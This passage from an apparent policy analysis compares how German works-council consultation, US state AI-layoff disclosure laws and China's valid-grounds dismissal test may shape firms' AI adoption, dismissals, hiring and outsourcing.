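The cost of consultation depends on how long the talks last. In the example of the insurer with forty claims handlers, AI saves 40,000 euros a year on each of twenty jobs. Six months of negotiation would cost 400,000 euros in lost savings, or four months' pay per job, far less than the 31 months' pay a dismissal might cost. But consultation also delays firms that don't plan to dismiss anyone, as most adopters so far seem not to. The delay can recur, because AI suppliers update their products often, and an update that adds new ways of monitoring staff can require a new agreement. Some companies limit these delays by negotiating a general agreement that covers later systems.

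Negotiation can be worth the time, because staff may cooperate more if they have an agreement that the works council can enforce than if they have only a manager's promise.

The coalition wants to let firms introduce software and updates faster while keeping works councils' rights. It asked employers and unions to propose rules by mid-October 2026. In September employers called for faster procedures and for limits on works councils' involvement during crises and restructurings, according to dpa-AFX's *Arbeitgeber* (2026). The metalworkers' union rejected this, as dpa-AFX's *IG Metall* (2026) reports. In December the DGB and the BDA agreed on a joint position on AI's economic opportunities but not on the role of works councils, according to *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026). The government's plans also include changes to the Works Constitution Act, according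 to Conventus Law, but the content of those changes is still open.

### American rules on disclosing AI's role

Some American states have chosen a much lighter approach. Larger employers already have to give official notice before mass layoffs, and these states now want the notices to show whether AI played a part. In the first year of New York's rule, no notice cited AI. Giella describes two newer laws, including Connecticut's, which took effect in October 2026 and uses layoff notices to find out whether job cuts are connected to AI or other technological changes.

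California's SB 951 will require employers, from July 2027, to tell employees if AI is responsible for a mass layoff, relocation or termination. The state's employment department will publish totals every quarter and study how AI affects hiring and the workplace. Members of both parties in Congress have proposed a similar national bill, which has not passed. Under it, both private employers and federal agencies would have to tell the Department of Labor when they lay people off because of AI.

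None of these rules makes a dismissal unlawful or adds severance. The main harm to employers is bad publicity, and many companies already name AI publicly when they announce job cuts, so the rules are unlikely to slow adoption much. Their value depends on the information they produce, which has a serious gap because an American firm that cut hiring instead of staff, as the Danish adopters did, would not have to file a notice. The federal bill could fill part of this gap, since Representative Sara Jacobs, one of its sponsors, says it would also collect data on changes in hiring and on retraining.

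Disclosure would probably work even less well where employers must also show valid grounds for dismissal. A Chinese employer that cites AI as the reason for dismissing one person now weakens its own case, so it will prefer to cite falling sales if it can. New York employers left AI off their notices even though citing it did not carry this legal risk.

### Where each design pushes adoption

Nobody has yet measured how any of these rules affects AI adoption, so the table is inferred from the rules, the models and the older evidence. "Entry" means the position of new firms relative to established ones.

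| Legal design | Dismissal | Hiring | Outsourcing | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test of valid grounds (China) | More expensive, especially for one person at a time | Less attractive where AI may soon do the job | More attractive for new work | Favours new firms |
| Severance instead of reinstatement (Germany, planned) | Cheaper for very high earners | Slightly more attractive for senior specialists | Little change | Small gain for start-ups that hope to sell |
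| Longer fixed-term contracts (Germany, planned) | No change for permanent staff | More attractive, but on temporary terms | Less need for agency staff | Removes an advantage of new firms |
| Works council rights (Germany) | Slower | Little change | More attractive in some cases | Favours firms without a council |
| Disclosure (US states) | Almost no change | Slightly less attractive than layoffs suggest, since unfilled jobs go unreported | Slightly more attractive | Little change |

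Germany's bill on fixed-term contracts would give established companies an option that new ones already have. In its first four years, a new German company can use fixed-term contracts of up to four years without giving a reason. Orrick expects the change to help established companies that are restructuring. New firms would keep other advantages. Most have no works council, and even where one exists, it can't force a company to accept a social plan in the first four years. That exemption doesn't cover companies created by restructuring existing ones, so an insurer couldn't obtain it just by moving its claims department into a new subsidiary.

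The high-earner rule could help start-ups indirectly by making other firms less reluctant to buy them, a problem Saint-Paul described. A buyer that could dismiss expensive engineers for a year's pay might offer more for the start-up. The effect is probably small because the rule covers so few people.

Employers can avoid only some of these rules by outsourcing. A German works council's power over monitoring doesn't extend to software that a supplier uses only on its own staff, but outsourcing a large part of the firm's work can itself oblige the employer to negotiate. In China, the Hangzhou court's examples of a major change might give employers more reason to move work than to automate it, since relocation can count as a valid ground for dismissal and AI does not.

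In the United States, outsourcing can also hide AI's role in dismissals. For example, an insurer might use AI to replace the outside call centre that handles its claims. The call centre then dismisses its staff and files the layoff notice, and it can truthfully give the lost contract as the reason.
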